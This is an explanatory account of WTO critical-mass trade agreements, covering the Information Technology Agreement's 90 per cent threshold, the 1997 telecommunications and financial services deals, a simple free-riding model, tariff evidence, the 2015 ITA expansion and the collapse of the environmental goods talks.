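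On a strict reading of the 90 per cent condition, eight participants appear to have been pivotal, although Canada is a borderline case. In practice, the wording of paragraph 4 left most of them with less power than this suggests. Participants could have called 89 per cent "approximately 90", and could have treated 87 per cent as "somewhat short" and gone ahead if their own main trading partners had joined. The Quad is very unlikely to have abandoned the whole agreement over Malaysia. But the agreement could not have gone ahead under this clause without the United States, the EC or Japan, because 75 per cent could not reasonably be called "somewhat short" of 90.

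The Singapore participants and Malaysia together accounted for about 89 per cent of world trade in information technology products. The other ten newcomers, none of which appears in the table of leading traders, together added between three and four percentage points, which took the total past 90 per cent.

Taiwan may have been pivotal to reaching the 90 per cent threshold, but it was not yet a member of the WTO. The annex allowed governments still negotiating their membership to take part and count towards the threshold. They promised to cut their tariffs on their own authority and to write the zero rates into their schedules when they joined.

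China was also negotiating its membership, and the Quad wanted it in the ITA, but China stayed out. It was the largest non-participant in the table, but its share of world trade, calculated the same way, was only between 2 and 3 per cent, small enough for the participants to start without it.

### Approving the schedules and cutting the tariffs

Before the final meeting, participants checked one another's draft schedules line by line. There were 25 schedules, including one for the whole EC and one for Switzerland and Liechtenstein together. The work was easy for products that everyone listed under the same customs code, but much harder for the 55 items that countries classified differently. For those items, each participant had to list the codes under which its customs service would admit them duty-free. Participants also agreed on a sentence for their schedules promising zero tariffs on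 these products "wherever the product is classified".

Because the agreement needed consensus, each of them could hold out. The United States entered a reservation against the EC's schedule because it believed that European customs officials had moved computer network equipment into a category with higher tariffs. It had already brought a WTO dispute over this, and it lifted the reservation to avoid delaying the agreement. The EC worried about flat-panel displays, which can serve as computer screens or televisions, but decided that the new sentence had resolved the problem.

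Poland and Panama had sent in their schedules after 1 March, too late for the other participants to review them. According to the notes to the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997), participants agreed to meet again in mid-April and, if they approved these schedules, to treat them as approved on 26 March. The threshold had already been met, so they had no reason to make the two countries wait.

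The standard timetable had four equal cuts, on 1 July 1997 and on 1 January of 1998, 1999 and 2000. In a sample schedule in the WTO's history, the tariff on chemical elements prepared for use in electronics starts at 6.9 per cent. Each cut removes a quarter of the original rate, and participants round the result to one decimal place, so the tariff falls to 5.2 per cent, then 3.5, 1.7 and zero.

Costa Rica, India, Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand each received extra time, until 2005 at the latest, to remove tariffs on a few products. This was a significant concession, since some developing countries had tariffs of more than 50 per cent on information technology goods.

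The EC agreed to cut its 7 per cent tariffs on semiconductors faster than the standard timetable, halving them in July 1997 and removing the rest in two steps by January 1999. In return, the United States speeded up its cuts on some goods, most of which had tariffs of 3 per cent or less, and opened its market for white spirits.

The first cuts took effect on time, as the Irish government told parliament in December 1997 (Oireachtas, 1997). Formal certification of the new schedules continued throughout 1998 because some governments needed domestic approval first.

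### Telecommunications and financial services

WTO members used the same approach for two services in 1997, but wrote no percentage into the agreements. Instead, the large economies decided whether to take part by judging whether enough others had made good offers.

Both negotiations were left over from the Uruguay Round. The basic telecommunications talks covered telephone calls, data transmission, mobile networks and satellite services. Governments bargained over whether to let foreign companies offer these services and own networks in their countries. Many countries still had a state telephone monopoly at the time.

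The talks were supposed to finish by 30 April 1996. As the deadline approached, the United States decided that too few countries had made adequate offers. American companies would have faced new foreign competitors at home while many markets abroad stayed closed. To keep the talks from collapsing, governments preserved the existing offers and extended the deadline to 15 February 1997.

On the last day of the extension, 69 governments made commitments, and the United States confirmed that it would join. WTO (1997), the organisation's February newsletter, put their share of the world's telecommunications revenue at over 91 per cent. The Quad and Australia alone had 77 per cent. The newsletter measured revenue rather than trade, which suits this sector because international services brought in only about a tenth of the total and the main benefit at stake was access to each country's domestic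 market.

The free-riding problem was even smaller than the 91 per cent suggests. Worldwide revenue in 1995 was about $602 billion. WTO members accounted for $570 billion of this, and the 69 governments for more than $550 billion. Members that had promised nothing therefore accounted for less than $20 billion, or about 3 per cent of the world total. Most of the revenue not covered by the 69 governments was in countries outside the WTO, which had no right to MFN treatment.

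The telecommunications protocol needed all 69 governments to accept it, but if some had not done so by 1 December 1997, those that had could decide to put it into force among themselves. A small country therefore could not block the deal by missing the deadline, but a large one that had accepted could still refuse to go ahead if another large market was missing.

Services negotiators had another way to limit free riding. At the end of the telecommunications talks, each government could file an exemption from MFN treatment, which let it favour some countries over others in the services it listed. Nine governments did so, including the United States, India and Brazil. ITA participants had no such option. If they thought too many countries had stayed out, they could only refuse to cut their tariffs.

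The possibility of an exemption gave American threats more force. One of Adeyemi's conditions under which critical mass can work is a "champion" country willing to threaten to close its market, or use other means, to get more from the rest. The United States was the champion in both services negotiations, and its market was large enough that others had to take it seriously.

The United States went further in financial services. In the summer of 1995, it concluded that other countries, especially the fast-growing economies of Asia and Latin America, had offered American banks and insurers too little access to their markets. It withdrew most of its offer and claimed a broad MFN exemption so that it could open its market only to countries that opened theirs.

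The EC persuaded the others to proceed without the United States. They put their offers into effect provisionally, with a right to change or withdraw them at the end of 1997. American firms could benefit in the meantime, so the United States, the world's largest financial market, was something of a free rider. The expiry date limited how long this could last and gave both sides a reason to resume negotiations, because the United States risked losing access its firms already had and the others could still hope for a better American offer.

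Governments reached a lasting agreement on financial services on 12 December 1997. Seventy of them improved their commitments, the United States gave up its broad exemption, and the WTO estimated that the deal covered more than 95 per cent of world trade in banking, insurance, securities and financial information.

A third services negotiation, on maritime transport, was less successful. Governments suspended it in mid-1996 and, as Adlung and Mamdouh recount, postponed it to a later trade round.

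## 2001–2017: Why the threshold is a share of trade, and how high it should be

In November 2001 WTO members opened the Doha Round, their first broad trade negotiation since founding the organisation. As in the Uruguay Round, they agreed to treat the results as a single package, so a government could, for example, withhold consent on customs procedures until it got what it wanted on farm tariffs. The rules allowed early agreements on separate subjects, but members reached few of them. A ministerial conference at Cancún collapsed in 2003 over whether to add four new subjects, and members dropped three of them the next year. At Nairobi in 2015 some governments refused to reaffirm the round's mandate. Nakatomi (2025), in *Utilization of Plurilateral Agreements and Their Limitations*, still described the round as suspended.

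Because of the deadlock, scholars looked again at the 1997 deals on information technology, telecommunications and finance. Adlung and Mamdouh report that the political scientist Robert Wolfe doubts these precedents, because the deals covered business left over from the Uruguay Round and so did not upset the balance of obligations that governments had just struck. Adlung and Mamdouh add that new technology had already made the old telephone regulations obsolete. They still see room for deals that leave no country worse off, especially in services, where most governments have so far promised little.

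### Why staying out pays

Complaints about free riding are much older than the GATT. In 1787 John Jay, who ran American foreign affairs, told Congress that the Dutch could not justly expect to get a privilege for nothing when France had given a great deal for it. *Do countries free ride on MFN?* (Ludema and Mayda, 2009) opens by quoting him.

A small model makes the problem precise. Let sᵢ be country i's share of world trade in a product. Whenever other countries cut their tariffs, country i gains sᵢ times their combined share. A large exporter sells more in every market that opens, and a large market is worth more to every exporter. If country i cuts its own tariffs, it pays 0.3 times sᵢ, because its producers face more competition at home. If S is the combined share of all the countries that cut, including country i, its net gain is:

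sᵢ × (S − sᵢ) − 0.3 × sᵢ

Suppose Norland has a share of 0.4, Sudland 0.3 and Westmark 0.2. Many small countries split the remaining 0.1 and never join. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between the results matter.

Without a threshold, each country does better by keeping its tariffs, whatever the others do. If all three countries cut their tariffs, Norland gains 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, from the other two's cuts and loses 0.12 from its own, for a net gain of 0.08. If Norland keeps its tariffs while Sudland and Westmark cut theirs, it still gains 0.20 and loses nothing. Sudland and Westmark have the same incentive, so no country cuts its tariffs and none gains.

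Now suppose the agreement takes effect only if participants account for at least 90% of trade, so that it fails if any of the three countries refuses. Norland now has to choose between 0.08 and nothing, instead of between 0.08 and 0.20, so it joins, and so do the others. Accepting also carries no risk, because no country has to cut anything unless all three accept.

Norland and Sudland can meet a threshold of 0.7 by themselves. Westmark would gain 0.08 by joining but 0.14 by staying out. Norland gains nothing overall, because the 0.12 it gains from Sudland's cut equals what it loses from its own.

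| Threshold | Norland (0.4) | Sudland (0.3) | Westmark (0.2) | Small countries (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: nobody cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9: all three cut | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.7: Norland and Sudland cut | 0 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The formula also gives a lower limit for a useful threshold. A participant gains only if the *other* participants together have a share above 0.3. Norland's own share is 0.4, so it gains only if all participants together have more than 0.7. In general, the threshold has to exceed the largest participant's share plus the cost of cutting tariffs (0.3 here). A country that expects its tariff cuts to hurt more will want a higher threshold, which fits the European Communities' insistence on 90 per cent in 1997.

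Negotiators have another reason to set the threshold high. A country has to join only if the others cannot reach the threshold without it, so a threshold just under the combined share of all the likely participants makes it hard for any of them to stay out. In the example, any threshold above 0.7 and up to 0.9 brings in Westmark. A threshold of 0.95 would also require some of the small countries, and the three large ones would then depend on governments that have little at stake and could demand a lot in return for joining.

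A share of trade is a better threshold than a number of countries because it roughly tracks what each participant gives the others. If any two countries could start the agreement, Sudland and Westmark could do so without Norland. Sudland would lose 0.03, Westmark would break even, and Norland would gain 0.20 while giving nothing in return. Two of the small countries could also start the agreement, although their tariffs hardly affect anyone.

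### Where real negotiations differ

The model assumes that cutting tariffs costs every country the same amount relative to its share of trade. If Westmark had high tariffs and weak producers, its cost might be 0.8 times its share. It would then lose 0.02 even if the other two joined, so no threshold could make joining worthwhile. Norland and Sudland would have to offer it something else, such as the longer timetables that several Asian countries received in 1997. A pivotal country may demand such favours even if it would gain without them, because the others need it to join.

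Some countries, however, gain from cutting their own tariffs, as many buyers of computers did, and have no reason to stay out. Adlung and Mamdouh note that Egypt and Honduras, which had taken no part in the telecommunications talks, later made commitments on their own initiative. Both could have continued to benefit from other countries' open markets without making commitments. They apparently cared more about keeping up in a sector that the rest of their economies depended on.

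The model also assumes that participants will abandon the agreement if they miss the threshold. Suppose the cost of cutting is only 0.2 times each country's share, and Westmark refuses to join. Norland would still gain 0.04 from a deal with Sudland alone, and Sudland would gain 0.06, so both would be tempted to lower the threshold and start. If Westmark expects this, it will refuse, because it gains 0.14 outside the agreement and only 0.10 inside. The loose wording of the Information Technology Agreement left its participants some room to start below the threshold.

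Economists disagree about whether governments would carry out a threat to abandon a deal when a country free rides. In Ludema's 1991 model, one country's free riding makes the talks break down for a time, and the fear of this keeps everyone in. In their 2009 article, Ludema and Mayda instead assume that countries can always stay out and let the rest go ahead, because participants would renegotiate any deal that punished outsiders at the participants' own expense. On that assumption, a threshold is useful only where the participants would really prefer no deal to a smaller one.

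### Evidence from tariffs

Free riding might matter less in practice than in theory. Negotiators can define a product so narrowly that only one country sells it. For example, a 1904 treaty between Germany and Switzerland cut the tariff on large dappled or brown mountain cattle that were raised at least 300 metres above sea level and spent a month each year grazing above 800 metres. Modern customs codes leave less room for such narrow definitions. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger have argued that outsiders gain nothing if participants balance their concessions exactly, because world prices then stay the same. But in one survey of Uruguay Round delegations, none had tried to calculate what it received from the others.

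Ludema and Mayda therefore looked for signs of free riding in the tariffs that governments had negotiated. Their theory starts with one importing country and several exporters that can offer it something in return for a lower tariff. An exporter with 40 per cent of the market gets four times as much from any tariff cut as one with 10 per cent. Its participation also makes the cut about four times as large, because the importer and its partners then take more of the benefit into account. So the larger exporter is willing to offer roughly sixteen times as much.

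The sum of the exporters' squared market shares therefore matters more than their number. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure concentration. Two exporters with 40 per cent of a market each supply 80 per cent in total, as do eight with 10 per cent each. The sum of squares is 0.32 for the pair and 0.08 for the group of eight, so the pair would offer about four times as much for a lower tariff. If free riding is a real problem, tariffs should be lower on goods that come from a few large exporters.

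For their main test, Ludema and Mayda measured how concentrated the foreign suppliers to the United States were in each of 75 manufacturing industries in 1993, when the Uruguay Round talks ended. They compared this with each industry's average US tariff from 1995 to 1999, when governments phased in the results. They controlled for the strength of imports in each industry and for the share of imports from Israel and Canada, which already had free trade agreements with the United States.

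When the index was 10 percentage points higher, the tariff was about 0.8 percentage points lower, a fifth of the sample average of 4.2 per cent. They estimated that US tariffs would have been a third lower if suppliers in every industry had been concentrated enough for all of them to negotiate.

The pattern might have another cause, such as American lobbies that happen to be strong in industries with many foreign suppliers. To check this, the economists predicted concentration in the US market from concentration in Canada's, which American lobbies are unlikely to affect. The result was similar but less precise. When they used a finer division into 386 industries, with the same controls, the effect was only about half as large, so its direction seems more certain than its size.

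Ludema and Mayda (2013), in *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?*, extended the test to more than 30 WTO members. A country that buys a large part of the world's supply of a product can push down the price by taxing imports, which shifts some of the cost to foreign producers. Without an agreement, such a country should therefore choose higher tariffs. Exporters can bargain this extra tariff away if they all take part, but not if many of them wait for others to make the concessions. As predicted, tariffs in the sample rose with the importer's market power where exporters were dispersed, and much less where exporters were concentrated.

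The 2013 article estimates that WTO negotiations made tariffs 22 to 27 per cent lower than they would have been without cooperation between governments. A draft by Ludema and Mayda (2011) put this reduction at 63 to 80 per cent of what bargaining over market power could achieve, and attributed the shortfall to free riding. Negotiations had reduced tariffs most on machines, transport equipment and instruments, and least on food, textiles and clothing. Footwear and scientific instruments were otherwise similar, but the concentration index was about 0.4 for footwear and 0.7 for instruments, and governments had cut footwear tariffs far less.

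A lack of public records showing which countries bargained over which tariff weakens these studies, and Ludema and Mayda had to infer participation from market shares. They also studied ordinary trade rounds, in which no threshold applied. Their results make it likely that free riding is a real but limited obstacle, and that critical mass is easiest to assemble for goods that a few countries dominate.

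### Why 80 per cent is hard to reach

Adlung and Mamdouh consider thresholds of 80 per cent or more difficult to meet because nearly all the major traders have to join. Any country with more than a fifth of the market can block an 80 per cent threshold alone, and a few mid-sized traders can block it together. Two governments are enough to meet it if each has 40 per cent of the market, but if the largest traders have 10 per cent each, eight governments have to agree, and each would offer less for the deal.

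A growing number of writers had concluded that closed agreements would be more practical. Adlung and Mamdouh reply that closed agreements also face a high bar, because adding one to Annex 4 requires consensus, and they recommend open agreements instead. They are probably right for tariffs and services, but this doesn't change how much trade an open agreement must cover.

Adeyemi is more cautious. She concludes that the critical-mass approach may not suit every negotiation, because it works only when participants can assemble enough of the market and free riding by the rest does not matter much.

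### The Warwick criteria

The most detailed proposal for using critical mass more widely came from the Warwick Commission, a group made up mostly of academics that the University of Warwick convened. In the Warwick Commission's *The Management of Global Trade* (2007), the group recommended that WTO members let some of their number go ahead with new rules if they met seven criteria:

- The rules must be necessary to protect or refine the existing bargain among members, or must bring a clear benefit to the world as a whole.
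- They must be binding, and members must be able to enforce them through the dispute procedure.
- Participants must extend the resulting rights to all members, but only participants take on obligations.
- Members must consider which countries could lose from the rules and how to deal with those losses.
- No other international organisation may be clearly better suited to the subject.
- Members must together provide the technical help, training and infrastructure that developing countries need to take part.
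- Any member that stays out at first must have an unqualified right to join later, on terms no more demanding than the first participants accepted.

The Commission did not include a percentage. It had discussed a voting system in which a decision would need support from countries that together held a certain share of world trade or income, and from a minimum number of countries. Some environmental treaties combine conditions in this way. The system was meant to protect both large and small countries, but the Commission rejected it for three reasons. Governments would struggle to agree on the figures, especially if different decisions needed different ones. Each vote would formally override the countries on the losing side. And voting was so contrary to WTO practice that members would be very unlikely to accept it.

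These reasons are weaker against a threshold in a single open agreement. In 1996 the negotiators had to agree on only one figure for one list of goods, and they did not override anyone, because outsiders took on no obligations. But the Commission's first reason still applies if governments want a general rule for critical mass, because a share that is safe for computers may be too low for a product that one outsider could come to dominate.

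### Large traders choose the subjects

Critics of critical mass object that it lets the largest traders decide what the WTO works on. Ludema and Mayda's theory supports part of this complaint. They find that the best way to limit free riding is to negotiate each tariff with the largest exporters only. This approach is close to the GATT's long-standing "principal supplier" rule, and it means that small exporters seldom get to make requests.

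Defenders reply that the small countries still receive the tariff cuts. In the example above, the small countries have a tenth of the trade but gain 0.09, more than Norland gains with four tenths. The Commission adds that the consensus rule does not guarantee small countries a real say either, since large ones can pressure them in private before anyone formally agrees.

This answers the complaint about who bears the burden, but it doesn't address who chooses the subjects. A country that exports shirts gains little from free trade in semiconductors. Large traders are least likely to reach critical mass on food, textiles and footwear, where exporters are dispersed, and many poor countries depend on these goods. An earlier study of US tariffs by Réal Lavergne, which Ludema and Mayda cite, found higher rates on goods that came mainly from developing countries, even after allowing for domestic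 politics. If members negotiated only critical-mass agreements, such tariffs would probably fall last. Broad rounds let small exporters trade their consent on one subject for gains on another, and the Warwick Commission acknowledges that critical mass reduces opportunities for such exchanges.

### Latecomers accept rules they did not write

The Warwick Commission's answer to the fear that latecomers will have to accept other countries' rules unchanged is the right to join on equal terms. *Open Plurilateral Agreements, Global Spillovers and the Multilateral Trading System* (Hoekman and Sabel, 2020) goes further and proposes a binding code of conduct for open agreements. Participants would have to help countries that want to join but lack the necessary institutions, and would have to report to the WTO's General Council every year. No country could be required to join, and an outsider could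 start a binding dispute procedure if participants demanded more of it than they had of themselves.

These protections would have helped several of the governments that have waited years to enter the procurement agreement, because existing parties could not have asked newcomers for more than they themselves had given. But even on equal terms, newcomers would have less influence over the rules than the founders. If the founders write a rule around their own institutions, a latecomer may need new agencies and laws to comply, while the founders change almost nothing. The problem is smaller for tariffs, since a zero tariff means the same thing in every country.

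### Whether regulation needs a threshold

The case for a threshold rests on how tariffs work, and it may not apply to agreements on regulation. According to standard economics, countries that exchange tariff cuts usually all gain overall, although some people within each country lose. The Warwick Commission warns that when governments adopt common regulations, whole countries can lose, for example because the common rule is expensive for their industries. A high threshold would not help these countries, and it might even put more pressure on a reluctant one by making its consent necessary.

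In *Plurilateral Cooperation in a Multilateral Trade Order*, Hoekman and Sabel (2020) agree with the Global Solutions Initiative that reforms which mostly benefit the country making them need no critical mass. They describe cooperation on good regulatory practice as "insensitive to free riding considerations". In the model, a country loses nothing by acting and may gain, so nobody benefits from waiting. An agreement is still useful because officials can compare methods and learn from one another's mistakes.

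Other regulatory agreements avoid free riding by limiting who benefits. For instance, two aviation authorities may accept each other's safety certificates once each is satisfied with the other's inspections. A country whose inspectors do not meet the standard gets nothing, so the two authorities can start without anyone else.

Nakatomi, who helped negotiate the Information Technology Agreement for Japan, thinks this approach is promising but limited. Governments still care about access to markets, and free riding may worry them even more in services than in goods. When the United States and the European Union negotiated a Trade in Services Agreement with other governments, they wanted to structure it as a free trade agreement so that outsiders would not benefit. The talks never produced an agreement. Nakatomi also expects regulators with very different systems to settle on the little they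 already have in common. If they set stricter conditions, fewer countries will be able to join.

Hoekman and Sabel's argument is convincing for reforms that leave the country adopting them better off, but many rules do not do that. A government that accepts limits on fishing subsidies, Adeyemi's test case, loses the support of its fleet, while every country that fishes the same waters benefits. If participants' boats catch less, an outsider's subsidised boats can also catch some of the fish left behind. The obstacles Adeyemi sees to a critical-mass deal on fishing include this sharing of fish and the difficulty of deciding which countries would have to take part.

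## 2010–2026: The technology agreement expands and one on environmental goods fails

Governments have completed only one large critical-mass agreement on tariffs since the 1990s. In December 2015, 24 participants in the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) agreed to remove tariffs on 201 more products. A similar group tried to do the same for environmental goods, but its talks collapsed a year later.

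### An ageing product list

ITA participants had meant to keep their list of products up to date. They discussed additions in 1997 and 1998 but could not agree, and the list stayed the same until 2015. In *Future-Proofing World Trade in Technology*, Lee-Makiyama (2011) contrasts this with a similar agreement on medicines, whose participants had already expanded their list three times, most recently by about 1,290 substances.

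Medicines are probably easier to keep up with than electronics, because a new drug is a new substance that officials can add to a list, while electronic products gain functions and keep their old names. By the mid-2000s, many printers could also scan, copy and send faxes, and many computer monitors could show television.

In 1996, the European Union kept televisions and most other consumer electronics out of the ITA, partly to protect Dutch and French television makers. It later classified some flat-panel monitors as televisions because they could show video from sources other than a computer. It also began charging tariffs on set-top boxes that could record and printers that could copy. The tariffs ranged from 3 to 14 per cent, according to *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012). EU governments were divided over the monitors. Denmark abstained in the vote, and Ireland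 warned against raising costs for technology manufacturers in Europe.

In 2008 the United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a WTO case against the EU over three high-tech products. World exports of these products exceeded $44 billion in 2009, according to the US Trade Representative's announcement *United States Wins WTO Dispute with EU on High-Tech Products* (2010).

The EU argued that its promise of duty-free entry depended on the technology of 1996. It said customs officials could reclassify a product that later gained the functions of another product still subject to tariffs, and that participants wanting duty-free entry for such products should negotiate a change to the list. The EU had offered several times to drop the disputed tariffs as part of a renegotiation. The others refused to make concessions for something they expected to win in the dispute, which delayed any expansion until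 the ruling.

The panel of judges ruled against the EU in August 2010. On monitors, it relied mainly on the sentence in the EU's schedule that promised zero tariffs on certain products "wherever the product is classified". The panel decided that a product that fits the description in a schedule does not lose duty-free entry merely because it can do something extra. A government that wants such a limit has to write it into the schedule. The panel accepted that extra functions could sometimes change a product's character and justify a new classification, which left some room for later disputes.

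The EU also pointed out that one of the measures was guidance that customs officers did not have to follow. The panel replied that the EU clearly expected officers to follow it and could take action against member states whose officers did not.

The United States and its partners based their case on the GATT, which requires every member to respect its own schedule. They did not claim that the EU had broken the ITA itself, and the panel considered the ITA's purpose irrelevant to what the EU had promised. Once participants in a critical-mass agreement have written its terms into their schedules, they owe those commitments to every WTO member. Both participants and outsiders can therefore enforce them through the ordinary dispute procedure.

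The EU did not appeal, and in June 2011 it restored duty-free entry for many of the printers and set-top boxes. But lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *EU Relents on Duty Free Status for Technology Products* that they expected more litigation because the change was so limited.

Conconi and Howse welcome the ruling because it effectively expanded the list and made free trade in technology more predictable. The ruling protected improved versions of listed products but could not add new products. Satellite navigation devices and video game consoles, for example, still had no guarantee of duty-free entry. Lee-Makiyama proposed that governments commit to whole categories, such as all telephone equipment, so that new products would enter duty-free unless governments negotiated an exception, but participants expanded the agreement by writing another list.

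### Expanding the agreement, 2012–2015

Six ITA participants (Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States) proposed expanding the agreement in May 2012, its fifteenth anniversary. *Tariff Cuts, Policy Uncertainty, and the Force of Many* (Chochua and Iodice, 2026) reports that negotiators soon had a draft list of about 357 customs codes. They suspended the talks in July 2013 because they disagreed over which products to cover, particularly liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels and machine tools.

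China was now at the centre of these disputes. In 1997 its share of trade had been small enough for the others to start without it. It had since joined and become such a large manufacturer of electronics that an expansion without it would have created a very large free rider. This made China a pivotal state, and it used its position to keep products off the list. The talks broke down again in November 2013 when it refused to give up its exclusions.

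In November 2014 China and the United States, the two largest economies, agreed on terms that restarted the wider talks. China then wanted everyone else to accept those terms, which left out LCD panels. South Korea, a major producer of the panels, insisted on including them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2014) reported that China and South Korea were unable to resolve their differences in eight days of talks that December.

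The United States, the EU, South Korea and China broke the deadlock on 18 July 2015 with a complicated package of concessions, according to Inside Trade's *ITA Parties Reach Breakthrough After U.S., EU Make Concessions; Taiwan Rejects Deal* (2015). Taiwan objected that the package was insufficient, but the others kept preparing to approve it. Six days later the participants, eventually including Taiwan, agreed on the 201 products. Chochua and Iodice largely credit the WTO's Director-General, Roberto Azevêdo, who stepped in after 17 unsuccessful rounds and steered governments towards products with broad support.

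The participants spent the autumn negotiating how fast each would cut its tariffs. They announced the final agreement on 16 December 2015, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Nairobi. The 24 participants represented 53 WTO members, counting the EU's member states separately, compared with the 82 then in the original ITA. India was the largest economy that chose not to join the expansion.

The WTO's *Ministerial Statement on the Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2015) valued world exports of the 201 products at about $1.3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world trade. The list included touch screens, advanced chips and medical scanners. Some markets had high tariffs on these products, such as 14 per cent on game consoles, 30 per cent on compact disc players and 35 per cent on video cameras.

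However, most trade in these products faced low or no tariffs. The WTO's briefing note *The Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products (ITA Expansion)* (2015) estimated that 88 per cent of participants' imports of these products would be duty-free by 1 July 2016, the date of the first tariff cut, and 95.4 per cent by 2019. Participants could take five years to phase out tariffs on a few sensitive products, and seven in the most exceptional cases.

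### What happens if coverage falls later

The expansion, like the original agreement, had a coverage threshold of about 90 per cent of trade. John Neuffer, head of the US Semiconductor Industry Association, was in Nairobi for the final talks. In *Nairobi Delivers ITA Expansion!* (2015), he recalls that the other participants waited several days for China to submit its revised schedule, and that they reached critical mass by approving it.

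China then also demanded an assurance that participants could discuss free riding if their share of trade later fell below critical mass. The original ITA included no such assurance, and its participants tested their share only once.

China was reasonably concerned that if manufacturers moved many of their factories from China to countries outside the expansion, the participants would face more free riding even though none of them had left.

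The others agreed to add a promise to the ministers' declaration that participants would hold discussions if the membership no longer represented a critical mass. Inside Trade's *Countries Reach ITA Expansion Deal After Compromise On 'Critical Mass'* (2015) described the compromise as non-binding.

The promise gives China a good reason to ask for a meeting but no right to restore its tariffs, which are bound at zero in its WTO schedule. To raise them lawfully, China would normally have to renegotiate the schedule under Article XXVIII of the GATT and offer compensation to the main exporters.

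A stronger clause could have allowed participants to suspend their tariff cuts whenever their combined share fell below, say, 80 per cent. This would have protected them better against free riding, but it would also have made the tariff cuts less dependable for a company deciding where to build a factory. A large participant could also have threatened to leave and bring the agreement below the threshold.

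### The failure on environmental goods

Fourteen WTO members, counting the EU as one, began negotiating an Environmental Goods Agreement in July 2014. They included the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The group eventually grew to 18 participants, representing 46 WTO members. They planned to remove tariffs on products such as solar panels, wind turbines and water filters, and to extend the cuts to all WTO members once they had critical mass. The original fourteen accounted for about 86 per cent of world trade in these products.

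In 2012 the governments of APEC, the Pacific Rim forum, had agreed to reduce their tariffs on 54 environmental products to 5 per cent or less. The negotiators started from that list but aimed to eliminate the tariffs and cover many more products. By late 2016 the list had grown to around 300.

Negotiators struggled to decide which products to include. Customs codes classify products by what they are or what they are made of, and seldom by whether they help the environment. A valve may go into a water treatment plant or an oil refinery. Bicycles replace some car journeys, but they are also ordinary consumer products whose manufacturers want protection. China wanted bicycles on the list, but the EU, which already had anti-dumping duties on Chinese bicycles, resisted including them.

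Ministers met in Geneva in early December 2016 to finish the agreement. China presented a new list of requests late in the talks, and the meeting ended without a deal. The EU blamed China. The Obama administration had a few weeks left in office, and the participants never completed the agreement. In 2023 a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, was still urging governments to revive talks on environmental products (ITIF (2023)).

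The failure is a useful test of the best-known explanation for the ITA's expansion. Winslett (2017), in *Critical Mass Agreements*, gives four reasons why the expansion succeeded:

- It had a narrow scope and was not tied to a larger package.
- Many WTO members took part, but not all of them.
- Negotiators concentrated on tariffs and left other trade barriers aside.
- They avoided nationalistic opposition.

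Winslett presents the technology agreement's expansion as a template for other negotiations, including those on environmental goods. The environmental goods talks also had a single subject, a limited group of governments and a focus on tariffs, but they failed. These features are therefore not enough for success, although they may still be necessary. The Doha Round had none of them and did worse.

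Nationalistic opposition is harder to judge. The dispute over bicycles might count, since the EU was protecting its own manufacturers. But South Korea and China were also protecting theirs when they fought over LCD panels, and the ITA expansion was still agreed. Unless we can say beforehand which disputes will arouse nationalistic opposition, citing it mostly amounts to saying that a deal succeeds when nobody objects too strongly.

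The industry's attitude probably made more difference. More than 80 trade associations supported the ITA expansion, according to Neuffer. Lee-Makiyama points out that electronics companies buy components from so many countries that tariffs mainly reduce their own profits. European bicycle makers have no such reason to welcome free trade in bicycles.

Timing may also have mattered. The ITA expansion talks looked like a failure in December 2014, about two and a half years after they began, but negotiators had another year under the same American president and used it to reach a deal. The environmental talks had lasted about as long when they collapsed, but Donald Trump took office the following month, so their negotiators didn't have that extra year. With only two cases, we can't tell whether the environmental agreement failed because of its subject or because it ran out of time.

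### What the expansion did to trade

Supporters of the ITA often cite the enormous growth in information technology trade since 1996, but figures for that trade vary widely. Conconi and Howse report $4 trillion of trade in products covered by the original agreement in 2008, while Chochua and Iodice report $2 trillion of exports in 2020. Even a reliable figure would not show what the agreement achieved, because people would have bought many more computers and phones even without it.

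Chochua and Iodice try to separate the effect of the 2015 expansion from this general growth, using 2012 to 2019 trade data from the 50 economies they count as participants and 176 others. They compare the products the expansion covered with similar products it did not, drawn from 151 customs codes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation later proposed for a third agreement. Imports of the two groups had followed similar trends before 2016.

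Their method combines three comparisons: before and after the expansion, covered and uncovered products, and participants and outsiders. Suppose Norland, a participant, increases its imports of covered products by 9 per cent and of uncovered ones by 4 per cent. The 5-point gap might be the agreement's effect, or covered products might have become more popular everywhere. If the gap in Westmark, an outsider, is 1 point, the estimated effect is 4 points.

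They first estimate each country's "market access" for each product and year, rather than comparing raw imports. Market access is roughly how much a country imports after allowing for how much each exporter can supply and for lasting ties between particular countries, such as a common language. They then estimate how much of the change in market access came from each of three sources.

| Source of the increase | Average change | Increase in market access |
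|---|---|---|
| Lower tariffs actually charged | 3.8 percentage points | 1.3% |
| Lower tariff ceilings | 7.9 percentage points | 1.1% |
| Participation in the expansion, beyond a country's own tariff changes | – | 2.0% |
| Total | – | 4.3% |

A lower ceiling can increase trade even if the tariff actually charged stays the same, because exporters have less reason to fear a rise.

Chochua and Iodice attribute the remaining 2 per cent, nearly half of the total, to coordination. If only the United States removes its tariffs on chips, sellers turn to the American market, and the extra competition there limits what each of them gains. If Europe and China remove theirs too, sellers have several large markets to supply, and removing tariffs has a stronger effect in each. Chochua and Iodice estimate the total increase in market access at 4 to 6 per cent.

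They test whether coordination depends on the size of the group by using an oddity of the agreement. Participants described ten of the 201 products in words, as they had done for some products in 1996, and each country decided which of its customs codes matched. For example, the United States classified polishing pads for chip-making as machine parts, the EU and China classified them as technical textiles, and Canada listed them under both headings. As a result, all 50 economies removed tariffs on some customs codes, while only one or two did so on others.

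The coordination effect was larger where the countries that removed their tariffs bought more of the world's imports. If S is their share, excluding the importing country itself, the estimated effect is:

−0.129 + 0.254 × ln(1 + S)

| Share of world imports | Estimated coordination effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2.6% |
| 66% | 0 |
| 80% | +2.0% |
| 90% | +3.4% |

The effect becomes positive at about two thirds of world imports, so Chochua and Iodice conclude that the usual 80 per cent benchmark for critical mass is too high.

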